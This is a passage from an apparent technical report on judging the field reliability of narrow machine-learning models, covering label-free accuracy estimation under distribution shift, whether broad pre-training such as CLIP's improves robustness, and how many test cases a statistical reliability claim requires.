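Hospitals can avoid these effects by hiding a model's predictions from doctors and comparing them with patients' outcomes, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did. This silent testing measures the model's accuracy but not its effect on care. Measuring that effect requires a comparison group like the one in MASAI. Silent testing is easiest before a hospital depends on the alarms. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently at the same time, but the four health systems were already relying on them to care for patients.

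## Estimating field accuracy without labels

A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains, and a lender may wait months to see who defaults. Such organisations have many field inputs but few correct answers to score a model against. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers often watch for changes in the input data instead, although such changes correlate only weakly with loss of performance. Other methods estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled field inputs. The impossibility theorems rule out a method that works for every shift, so each of these methods assumes something about what has stayed the same.

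### Importance weighting

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. Let e(x) be the chance that the model is wrong on input x. If P(y|x) is the same in both settings, so is e(x), and the field error is

Σ P_field(x) × e(x) = Σ P_test(x) × w(x) × e(x), where w(x) = P_field(x) / P_test(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution, so a developer can estimate it from n labelled test cases:

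field error ≈ (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Half the images in the vans are taken at night, compared with 5% of the test set. Each day image in the test set therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each night image a weight of 10. The model got 190 of the 9,500 day images and 150 of the 500 night images wrong. The weighted error is (0.53 × 190 + 10 × 150)/10,000 = 16%, which is the true field error. The estimate has a margin of about ±2 points, compared with ±0.4 for the original test score, because it depends mostly on the 500 night images.

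The method fails when the field contains inputs that never occur in the test set. Suppose a fifth of the vans' images show snow, the test set has none, and the rest are half day and half night. The weight for snow would be 0.2/0, which is undefined. The other images contribute 0.8 × 84 = 67.2 points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 67.2% to 87.2%. A program that calculates weights only for the test images would still report 84%.

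Under label shift, the weights are ratios of label frequencies instead, and a developer can estimate them without field labels. But the developer can't tell from the data which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose half the patients in a test set have an infection, 90% of the infected and 30% of the others have a fever, and a model diagnoses infection whenever there is a fever. Its test accuracy is 80%. At a new clinic, 36% of patients have a fever instead of 60%. If patients with and without a fever are each as likely to be infected as before (covariate shift), the model's accuracy there is 83%. If infection is rarer but fever is as common as before among both the infected and the uninfected (label shift), accuracy is 72%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to prove that no single method can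 be right in both cases.

### Selective labels and faulty records

The labelled cases may be a biased selection. A hospital knows a patient's level of troponin, a sign of heart damage, only if a doctor ordered the test. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) correct for this and for covariate shift together by weighting each labelled case by w(x)/π(x), where π(x) is the probability that a patient with features x has a label. If patients over 80 are twice as common at the new hospital, and only a quarter of those at the old one had the test, each labelled patient over 80 has a weight of eight. Such large weights make an estimate unstable, so Ulichney and Coston combine them with a second model that predicts the loss for each patient.

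They tested the method on intensive care records, using a prediction model trained at one hospital and applied at three others with different patient populations. They simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true error, and made labels scarcer for older patients, who were at higher risk. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. An estimator that corrected only for the change in patient population overstated the error, and did so by more when whether a patient had a label depended more strongly on the patient's features. With real laboratory results, the estimators often disagreed, but nobody can tell which was closest because doctors never ordered the missing tests.

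The method also requires that the decision to test depend only on recorded features. This assumption fails when a doctor orders a troponin test because the patient looks unwell, if that impression isn't recorded, and analysts can't detect this from the data. In simulations, the estimates became more biased as an unrecorded factor had more influence.

Faulty data can also look like a change in the population. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If the software fails to match some users to their listening records and fills in zeros, recorded activity also falls, but nobody has become more likely to leave. Importance weighting can't distinguish these cases. After the software fault, it gives extra weight to test users with zero activity,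 most of whom really had stopped listening.

Leest and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the true F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV on a scale from 0 to 1. Importance weighting was off by 0.01 when behaviour changed, but by 0.16 when they set the activity of half the users to zero. Assuming no change at all would have been off by only 0.09 in the second case. Optimal transport, which assumes that the records changed but the outcomes did not, was off by 0.41 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Leest and colleagues propose logging faults in the data pipeline, reproducing them on old labelled data, and reweighting separately for changes in the population. This generally improved the estimates in tests with simulated faults, but it can correct only for faults that appear in the logs.

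### Confidence and agreement

Confidence-based methods estimate accuracy from the model's own outputs. The simplest averages the probabilities the model assigns to its chosen answers and uses that average as the estimate. This works only if the model is calibrated in the field, and calibrating it on test data does not ensure that.

Garg and colleagues instead choose a confidence threshold so that the share of test cases above it equals the test accuracy. They then estimate field accuracy as the share of field cases above the same threshold. For the camera model, 96.6% of test images would lie above the threshold. If 85% of the vans' images did, the estimate would be 85%. On satellite images from WILDS, this method's estimates were off by 2.7 points on average, compared with 12.8 for average confidence.

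The threshold method was much less accurate when the field contained subgroups absent from training, such as new kinds of animal within a familiar class. Its average error on four such datasets ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, although it still did better than the alternatives. Garg and colleagues prove that the method is exact for a simple task in which only the reliability of a shortcut changes. However, the method overestimates accuracy if the most clear-cut examples of each class disappear in the field.

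The best estimator also varies between studies. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) found that the threshold method was off by almost 6 points on two groups of Amazon reviews, and average confidence by about 4. Garg and colleagues had measured errors of 1.6 and 2.4 points, respectively, for the same methods on reviews from the same collection.

Overall accuracy can hide failures on rare classes. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore calibrate confidence separately for each class, which lets them estimate sensitivity and positive predictive value as well as accuracy. They report that their tool reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks.

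A developer can also measure agreement between models without labels. According to *Agreement-on-the-Line*, when neural networks' test and field accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree lie on nearly the same line. A developer with several networks can calculate how often each pair agrees on test inputs and on field inputs, fit a line to these rates on the probit scale, and use it to convert test accuracy into an estimate of field accuracy. For the satellite images, the agreement line converts a test accuracy of 60% into an estimated field accuracy of 54.8%, compared with 53.1% from the line fitted with field labels.

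The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of three estimators across many networks. The agreement estimates come from a refined version of the method that also uses each network's agreement with the others.

| Shift | R² of agreement line | Average confidence | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial snow | 0.974 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
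| Satellite images | 0.995 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.5 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| Tissue slides | 0.226 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 5.5 |

A developer can compute the R² column without field labels, and so know in advance not to put much trust in the estimates for wildlife cameras and tissue slides. The method also doesn't require many separate networks. When it used copies saved during a single training run, its average error was 2.2 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

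A good fit does not guarantee an accurate estimate. The match between the two lines is an observation about neural networks on these benchmarks, and it did not hold for other kinds of model. Networks that rely on the same shortcut can also agree on wrong answers. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that agreement may rise when predictions are consistently incorrect.

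### Testing for a drop larger than a set margin

A buyer may only need to know whether accuracy has fallen by more than some tolerable amount. The Suitability Filter (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) is a statistical test for this. It uses a logistic regression to estimate the probability that each answer is correct, based on signals such as the model's confidence. The developer fits the regression on labelled data from the original source, applies it to both test and field inputs, and compares the average probabilities.

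The test's null hypothesis is that field accuracy is too low. The result is "suitable" only if the data are strong enough to reject that hypothesis, and "inconclusive" otherwise, so a model can't be approved just because the field sample is too small to be informative.

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images with a margin of zero and a significance level of 5%. In the 8,400 or so trials where field accuracy was more than 3 points below test accuracy, the filter never approved the model, though it did approve some models with smaller drops. When field accuracy was more than 3 points higher, it approved the model at least 80% of the time. On images from the shifted period, its rate of wrong approvals was 1.8%.

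The 5% limit on wrong approvals holds only if the estimated probabilities are calibrated both in the field and on the test data. Developers can correct for miscalibration with a small labelled field sample. If the regression overstates accuracy by 4 points in the field and 1 point on the test data, they should change a margin of 5 points to 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 points. Pouget and colleagues limit the filter to covariate shift and average accuracy, and say it doesn't address safety-critical uses in which performance on each case matters.

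### Changed inputs and lost accuracy

Many monitoring systems check only whether the inputs have changed, which can reveal little about accuracy. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) describes a model that predicted income from Californians' census records with an error rate of 17.1%. Average inputs in Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by comparable amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes another income model, built on men's records, that was 9.5 points more accurate on women's.

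An alarm that goes off whenever the inputs change would have flagged all three cases as failures. Collecting more data makes false alarms more likely, because a large enough sample will reveal even a trivial difference. The check can also miss real drops in accuracy, as happened with the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set.

### When to buy labels

Cao uses changes in the inputs to decide when to request labels, but raises an alarm only on the evidence of the labels. If a firm labels every hundredth case and the model gets worse just after one of them, 99 unlabelled cases pass before the firm gets any new evidence. Cao proves that, in the worst case, no rule based only on past labels can avoid a delay of about this size, whereas a rule that starts intensive labelling when the inputs shift can. However, this rule requested almost every label after a harmless shift.

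Even when every case is labelled, detecting a rise in the error rate takes time. Suppose the firm tolerates an error rate of 20% and a 1% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 cases. Detecting a rise to 27.8% would then take about 660 cases, according to Cao's formula.

A firm can estimate accuracy more precisely from a fixed number of labels by favouring cases where errors are likely and weighting the results to match the field. Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, shows that combining this sampling method with dividing cases into groups gives unbiased and more precise estimates. If the delivery firm labelled 117 day images and 383 night images instead of 500 random ones, its margin of error would shrink from about ±3.2 points to ±2.6, because the model's correctness varies more among night images.

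Unlabelled cases can help too. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) have a second model label them, then use a few true labels to correct its bias. Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 12% across all the vans' images. If they imply 13% on a sample of 500 images where the true rate is 16%, the estimate is raised by 3 points to 15%. The correction removes the bias however poor the second model is, and the method's false-alarm guarantee needs no assumption about the shift. Monitors that use no true labels need such an assumption. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) treat uncertain answers as probable errors. Their guarantee holds only if the share of cases wrongly flagged in the field is no larger than the share wrongly flagged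 on the original data plus the share of field errors missed.

When choosing between models, it is only worth labelling cases on which they disagree. The method in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stops buying labels when no remaining label could change the choice, or when the possible gain is worth less than the next label costs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it achieved nearly the same accuracy with 612 labels as a comparable method did with 7,065. The paper also shows that if the labelled cases are unrepresentative enough to favour the wrong model, more labels only make the wrong choice more certain.

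### What the estimate adds to an assurance argument

Unlabelled field data can supply much of the operational profile that a test score lacks. By counting night images, the delivery firm can estimate an error rate of 16% and reject a claim of at most 5% before anyone labels an image from the vans. A favourable estimate gives the claim weaker support, because the firm must then assume that the test set covers every kind of field input and that the correct answer for each input has not changed. Unlabelled inputs can help the firm check the first assumption, but checking the second requires field labels or outside knowledge.

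Concept shift violates the second condition and may not change the inputs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who change their methods without changing the overall distribution of transactions, so label-free detectors can't detect the change. Suppose a bank's model approves all payments of a certain kind, and 1% of them were fraudulent when the bank tested the model. Criminals then learn to imitate these payments, and the fraudulent share rises to 10%. If the payments look the same as before, the importance weights, the model's confidence and its agreement with other models won't change. Every estimate will stay at 99% while accuracy falls to 90%. If the bank investigated 500 of these payments at random, it would expect to find about 50 frauds instead of five.

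## Whether narrow training helps or hurts reliability

A buyer who can't yet measure a system's accuracy in the field may have to judge it by how its developers built it. One of their main choices is whether to train a model only on data for the task or to adapt a model already trained on much broader data. People disagree about which gives the more reliable system, partly because "narrow" can mean three different things.

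A task is narrow if the system gives one kind of answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Training data are narrow if they come from few sources or cover few conditions. Conditions of use are narrow if the inputs in the field vary little. A system can be narrow in some of these ways and not others. The camera model in the delivery vans has a narrow task and was trained mostly on daytime images, but the vans also drive at night. A model that inspects bottles on one production line has a narrow task and narrow conditions of use, whether its developers trained it on bottles alone or started from a network trained on millions of photographs.

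### The case for bounded tasks

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that advanced AI can consist of many services, each developed for its own task, with no need for a single general agent. He writes that stable products built for a specific purpose are well suited to extensive testing before deployment. Developers set limits on a product's purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects, so testers know which behaviour to look for. If development stays separate from use, people use the same product that testers approved. Developers can also collect failures from every deployed copy and correct them in the next version.

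Safety engineers reason in a similar way when they restrict a claim to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. Suppose the delivery firm decides that only light (day or night) and weather (clear, rain or snow) matter for its camera model. With 500 labelled images of each of the six combinations, or 3,000 images, it can measure accuracy in each to within about four percentage points and then calculate the accuracy for any mix of them. If the firm keeps its vans off the road at night, it needs only half the images. Nobody could list the relevant conditions in this way for a general assistant that accepts any request.

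The method depends on listing the conditions that affect the model. Twenty yes-or-no conditions make more than a million combinations, too many to sample one by one. Developers can also leave out a condition because they don't know it matters, as with the metal markers that helped a network recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

Drexler accepts broad training data even for systems with bounded tasks. His main example is machine translation, which is bounded because the system only turns one text into another. Translating well still takes knowledge of sport, technical subjects, cultural references and human motives, so developers have good reason to train on text of every kind. He cites a Google model that handled 12 language pairs almost as well as the best models built for a single pair.

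Translation also shows that a bounded task can have inputs nobody could list, since people may submit any sentence. The training examples and the scoring method define the task implicitly, without a formal definition of correct translation. Drexler is mainly concerned with powerful systems that pursue dangerous goals. A system that can only return a translation has little scope to do that, but it can still make harmful errors, such as mistranslating the dose on a prescription.

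### The case against narrow data

The opposing argument is that narrow training data contains few exceptions to the shortcuts a model might learn. A model trained on one hospital's scans seldom meets a case in which that hospital's habits point to the wrong answer, so training does little to correct the model for relying on them. According to the theory of Nagarajan and colleagues, a model relies less on a shortcut, such as identifying cows by the grass behind them, when its training data includes many varied exceptions, such as cows on sand. A held-out test set from the same narrow source also has few exceptions.

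Small changes can also move inputs outside the range of a narrow model's training data. A network trained on images from a single scanner has no examples of how images differ between scanners, so it can't learn to ignore those differences. A larger and more varied training set can also reduce the differences between retrained copies of a model, as it did in the speech study by Ginjala and colleagues.

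Both arguments can be right, because the case for narrowness is about the task and the case against it is about the data. They conflict when a developer has to decide whether to start from a broadly trained model, which may handle change better but is harder to test.

### Broad data and CLIP

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known evidence for broad training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each text. Training moves an image's numbers closer to those of its own text and further from those of the other texts in the same batch of 32,768.

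To sort photographs into classes, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP chooses the description whose numbers are closest to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the classes.

OpenAI tested CLIP on seven image collections that differ from ImageNet in natural ways, including sketches, artworks and video frames. ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, made five times as many mistakes on these collections as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models, which are not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples, reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted images by up to 75%.

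Broad training also preserved details that narrow labels can omit. Radford and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features of different networks, and CLIP's features gave 14.7 points higher accuracy on German traffic signs than those of the best ImageNet network. ImageNet has only one class for all traffic and street signs, so training on it does not reward a network for telling them apart. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the gap.

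CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, any of which could have made it more robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five of these differences: the number of training images, their source, the use of captions in training, the wording of the class descriptions, and the method of comparing matched and unmatched pairs.

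Researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures to isolate the effect of captions. They trained some models on these captions and others on the class labels. Both kinds followed roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on shifted images, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

The team then trained a model on 15 million varied Flickr images with almost no use of language. The model learned its features from the images alone, and the team used the captions only to find class names for about 11% of the images. Its accuracy on shifted images averaged 18.8%, compared with 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions. The class descriptions, the training method and the number of images did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Adding more images from the same source moves a model along the line relating standard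 and shifted accuracy without raising its effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the source of the images accounts for nearly all of the gain in robustness, and they attribute that gain to greater diversity. But they compared whole collections, so the gain could come from the variety of the web images or from some of them happening to resemble the test images.

### Were the shifted images already in the training data?

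Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for copies and close matches of the test images in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. About 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. The team then removed every LAION image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet image did, 8.3 million of about 201 million images.

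After retraining, accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

This filter removed sketches of dogs that resembled the test's sketches of dogs, but left many other drawings in place. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in one such filtered collection were still renditions (drawings, paintings and similar pictures). To remove all renditions, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and kept 57 million images that were very likely photographs. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs and renditions.

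The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of CLIP models trained on 57 million images of different kinds.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Accuracy on renditions was less than half as high when the training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would make up for the missing renditions. The 17.8% figure may still be too favourable, because the team set its classifier so that 98% of the images it accepted were photographs, which implies that roughly a million of the 57 million were something else.

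On test photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, however, models trained only on web photographs had as much effective robustness as models trained on web images of every kind. Web photographs probably already include many odd backgrounds and viewpoints, so coverage may explain this result too. Photographs did help a little with drawings, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

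Broad training thus protects a system mainly against conditions that its training data at least roughly cover. A buyer can learn more by asking whether the data include conditions like its own than by asking how many images they contain. A developer with a narrow task can also use this finding, because 13 million suitable images improved accuracy on renditions more than tens of millions of additional photographs did.

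### Robustness lost in adaptation

Developers usually adapt a broad model to their task by training it on labelled examples, which can make it narrower. Radford and colleagues trained a new final layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labelled images and left the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifted collections fell slightly. Accuracy rose on the rebuilt ImageNet test set but fell by 4.7 points on renditions and by 3.8 points on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in varied settings.

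Adapting CLIP to ImageNet removed most of its effective robustness. The loss to a user was small, though, because the adapted model gained 9.2 points on ImageNet and was only slightly worse on shifted images. Effective robustness fell mainly because the model did not also improve on shifted images, as would normally happen with a gain that large on ImageNet.

Training the whole network can hurt reliability more. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared linear probing, which trains only the final layer of a pre-trained model, as in the CLIP experiment, with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Across ten shifts, fine-tuned models averaged 85% accuracy on familiar data and 59% on shifted data, while probed models averaged 83% and 66%. On these averages, fine-tuning is more accurate overall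 only if fewer than about 22% of cases in deployment come from the shifted source.

A small example shows how fine-tuning can cause this. Suppose the correct answer is 2a + 2b, where a and b are two properties of the input, and pre-training has produced the useful feature a + b. The final layer multiplies this feature by a weight that starts at 0. In every training example, b is 0.

Linear probing raises the weight to 2, so the output becomes 2a + 2b, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning changes both the weight and the feature, but only the part of the feature that depends on a, because b is always 0 in training. Gradient descent in very small steps ends with a feature of about 1.6a + b and a weight of about 1.25. The output is then about 2a + 1.25b, which is correct for every training example but wrong for any input where b is not 0.

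If the final layer starts with a weight of 2, it already fits the training data, and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing first and full fine-tuning afterwards. In their experiments, this scored 1 point higher than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data and 10 points higher on shifted data, with a similar amount of computing. Stopping fine-tuning early did not solve the problem. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues proposed averaging each weight of the fine-tuned network with its value before fine-tuning, which also restores some of the lost robustness.

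Fine-tuning can beat linear probing under shift when the pre-trained features are poorer, or when the shift is mild, as in the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. Both methods also did better than training from scratch, so these results don't support training on narrow data alone.

The source of the adaptation examples also matters. In these experiments, they came from a different source than the shifted test data. But a hospital that tunes a sepsis model on its own past records, as some did with version 2 of Epic's model, fits it to the place where it will be used. The risk of lower reliability returns if the hospital's patients or methods change, or if it shares the tuned model with another hospital.

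### Where specialists win

A model built for one task can still beat a general one. Zero-shot CLIP classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, less than simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that looked like MNIST digits. CLIP also did poorly compared with specialised models at distinguishing types of car, flower and aircraft, and its accuracy could be close to chance at estimating the distance to the nearest car in a photograph.

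General models have improved a great deal since 2021, so these scores don't show what current ones can do. The reason for the failure on digits is still relevant, because any training set leaves something out. Radford and colleagues write that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation. It relies on a training set so large and varied that new data will hopefully resemble something in it, an assumption they call naive.

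The comparison on digits also favours the specialist, since the logistic regression was trained and tested on digits from one source. A specialist is hard to outperform when conditions are that stable, as they were for the rebuilt MNIST digits. The result could differ on digits from another source, such as photographs of house numbers.

Specialist models lose much of their advantage when a general model also gets labelled examples. On most of the datasets in the CLIP study, a classifier trained with labels on CLIP's features was 10 to 25 percentage points more accurate than zero-shot classification. The table gives the study's accuracy figures, in per cent, for models estimating people's age group from faces in FairFace, a public dataset. One of the models is a specialist also called FairFace.

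| Model | White faces | All other faces |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace specialist | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 57.1 | 54.3 |
| CLIP with a trained final layer | 63.8 | 63.1 |

The specialist beat zero-shot CLIP on both groups, but CLIP with a trained final layer beat the specialist. None of these figures involves a dataset shift, so they show how well each model learned the task but not how well it would perform under one.

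The closest evidence in medicine comes from Yajnik and colleagues, who found that pathology foundation models had an advantage over older networks, even though such models retain hospital signatures. Their training data come from many laboratories but are narrow in subject, consisting only of tissue images. The results therefore support training on varied data within a field, but don't show that a medical model needs to learn from the whole internet. A harder test would compare these models with a specialist model trained on labelled slides from as many hospitals.

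### What broad models add to testing

For a developer who expects conditions to change, the best combination is probably broad training, careful adaptation and a narrow use. Drexler's translation system is an example. The drawback is that such a model has abilities the task does not require, and testers have to find out whether those abilities matter.

Radford and colleagues acknowledge that a model like CLIP can have a wide range of capabilities, many of which become clear only through testing. Anyone who can edit the class descriptions can create a new classifier without training the model further. For example, a shop could add "shoplifter" as a class, and CLIP would label some customers as shoplifters even if the images showed no evidence of theft.

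A developer can prevent this by giving CLIP a fixed list of descriptions, since it can then answer only from that list. But Fang and colleagues found in more than a hundred experiments that the wording of the descriptions could change accuracy substantially. When Radford and colleagues switched to the class names chosen by ObjectNet's creators, accuracy on that dataset rose by 2.3 points. A supplier who rewrites the descriptions should therefore repeat the tests, as it would after retraining.

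Abilities that a task doesn't require can also affect which of the permitted answers a model gives. CLIP learned to read text in images, so a word printed on an object could influence how it classifies that object. Tests of a package-sorting model should therefore include packages with misleading labels if the model can read, but not if it can't.

A system that writes free text can't be restricted to a fixed list of answers. A translator built on a general language model might answer a question instead of translating it, and limiting its output to text wouldn't prevent this. Drexler expects that optimising a system for translation quality and efficiency would make it use its knowledge only for translating. Testers can check this with inputs that invite other behaviour, such as questions and commands, but they can't try every such input.

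Broad training data are also harder to describe. Even with 19,000 hand-labelled examples, the LAION classifiers at their strictest settings did not sort 64% of the collection into either photographs or renditions. OpenAI's training set for CLIP is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect it. Exact copies of test images are a smaller concern. Radford and colleagues checked 35 datasets for overlap with their training data and estimated that the overlap raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any of them.

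The van model's developers can count the night images in their training set and check whether it includes any images of snow. If they had started from CLIP, they would have to test the model on snow to find out how well CLIP's training had prepared it.

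## What an assurance claim for a narrow system can rest on

The buyer of a model needs a statement of how it will perform in use, backed by evidence. The most direct evidence is a random sample of field cases with known correct answers. A few hundred cases are enough to measure a high error rate, such as the camera model's 16% in the vans, but claims about rare failures need far more.

### How many cases a claim needs

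Suppose a system has handled n independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can claim only that the risk is at most about 3%. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

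A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 failure-free cases for 95% confidence, or about 46,000 for 99%. Assessors used this target for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station (*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022)).

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then need 47,000 cases. A system also has to be much more reliable than the claim requires to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in 10,000, it will complete 30,000 cases without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 50% chance, its true failure rate must be no higher than one in 43,000.

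*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans for some failures by assuming that the true failure rate is about half the rate the buyer will tolerate. In its formula, the number of cases needed for 95% confidence is about 7.7 divided by the tolerated rate, which gives roughly 150 cases for a limit of 5% and 77,000 for a limit of one in 10,000.

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent and occur in the same proportions as in the field. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 30,000 in 50 minutes, but they all come from one drive in one kind of weather. The labels must also be correct. If labelers make one mistake in 1,000, they will mislabel about 30 of the 30,000 cases, which is enough to hide a real failure or create a false one.

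### Where testing runs out

Some safety targets are far too strict for any test to verify. Regulators have asked that the critical systems of civil aircraft fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to a calculation cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

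They consider an observer who has no prior knowledge of a program and has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing. Only very strong prior knowledge can reduce the testing needed. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of lasting a million essentially has to believe that before the test begins.

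A good development process provides only limited support for an assurance claim. If a team's method has met its target in all n of its past projects, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next project will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes in five projects, this is 86%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the next project may differ from the earlier ones.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion by calculating how long testing would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear on one test machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

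They describe one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Many narrow machine-learning systems partly fit this exception. A hospital that sees 100 scans a day would need 300 days to collect 30,000 live cases, whereas a computer can run a model on 30,000 stored scans much faster. But someone still has to establish the right answer for each scan, which at five minutes a scan would take a radiologist 2,500 hours.

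Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the surrounding system so that no software needs to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which a plant's designers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the required safety.

### Adding up the kinds of input

Random field cases are often unavailable before deployment. Developers can then test each kind of input separately and weight the results by the operational profile:

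field failure rate = Σ (frequency of input type) × (failure rate on that type)

Suppose a system has passed all 300 tests on a type of input that makes up 98% of its use, so its failure rate there is at most 1%. The developers have no tests for the other 2%. Littlewood and Strigini suggest the conservative assumption that the system always fails on such untested inputs. The overall failure rate is then at most 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.98%.

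More testing on the common inputs could never bring this limit below 2%, but a few tests on the rare ones could. If the system also passed six random tests from the untested 2%, the 306 tests together would match the profile, and the 3/n rule would put the limit on the overall failure rate at just under 1%. That limit would apply only to the average. After six passes, a failure rate of up to 39% on the rare inputs would still be plausible, which matters a great deal if those inputs involve, for example, children crossing the road.

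The developers could instead stop the system from acting on kinds of input it has not been tested on. If a detector catches 90% of these inputs and passes them to a person, those that still reach the model make up only 0.2% of all inputs, and the limit falls to about 1.2%. The developers would then need separate evidence that the detector catches 90%.

Inputs grouped into a few broad types may still differ greatly within each type. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, instead divide the inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell, they estimate how often inputs fall there and how often the model errs on them, then multiply the two estimates. They add up the results to get an overall error rate and calculate its margin of error. In their main example, the inputs are points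 in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells.

The method is hard to extend to photographs. Splitting each of 100 pixels into dark and light gives about 10³⁰ cells, nearly all of them without data. For an empty cell, Zhao and colleagues take the model's most common answer as the correct label, so a model that is consistently wrong there would appear to be right. They present this as provisional and acknowledge that the lack of labelled data is a basic difficulty in assessing these systems.

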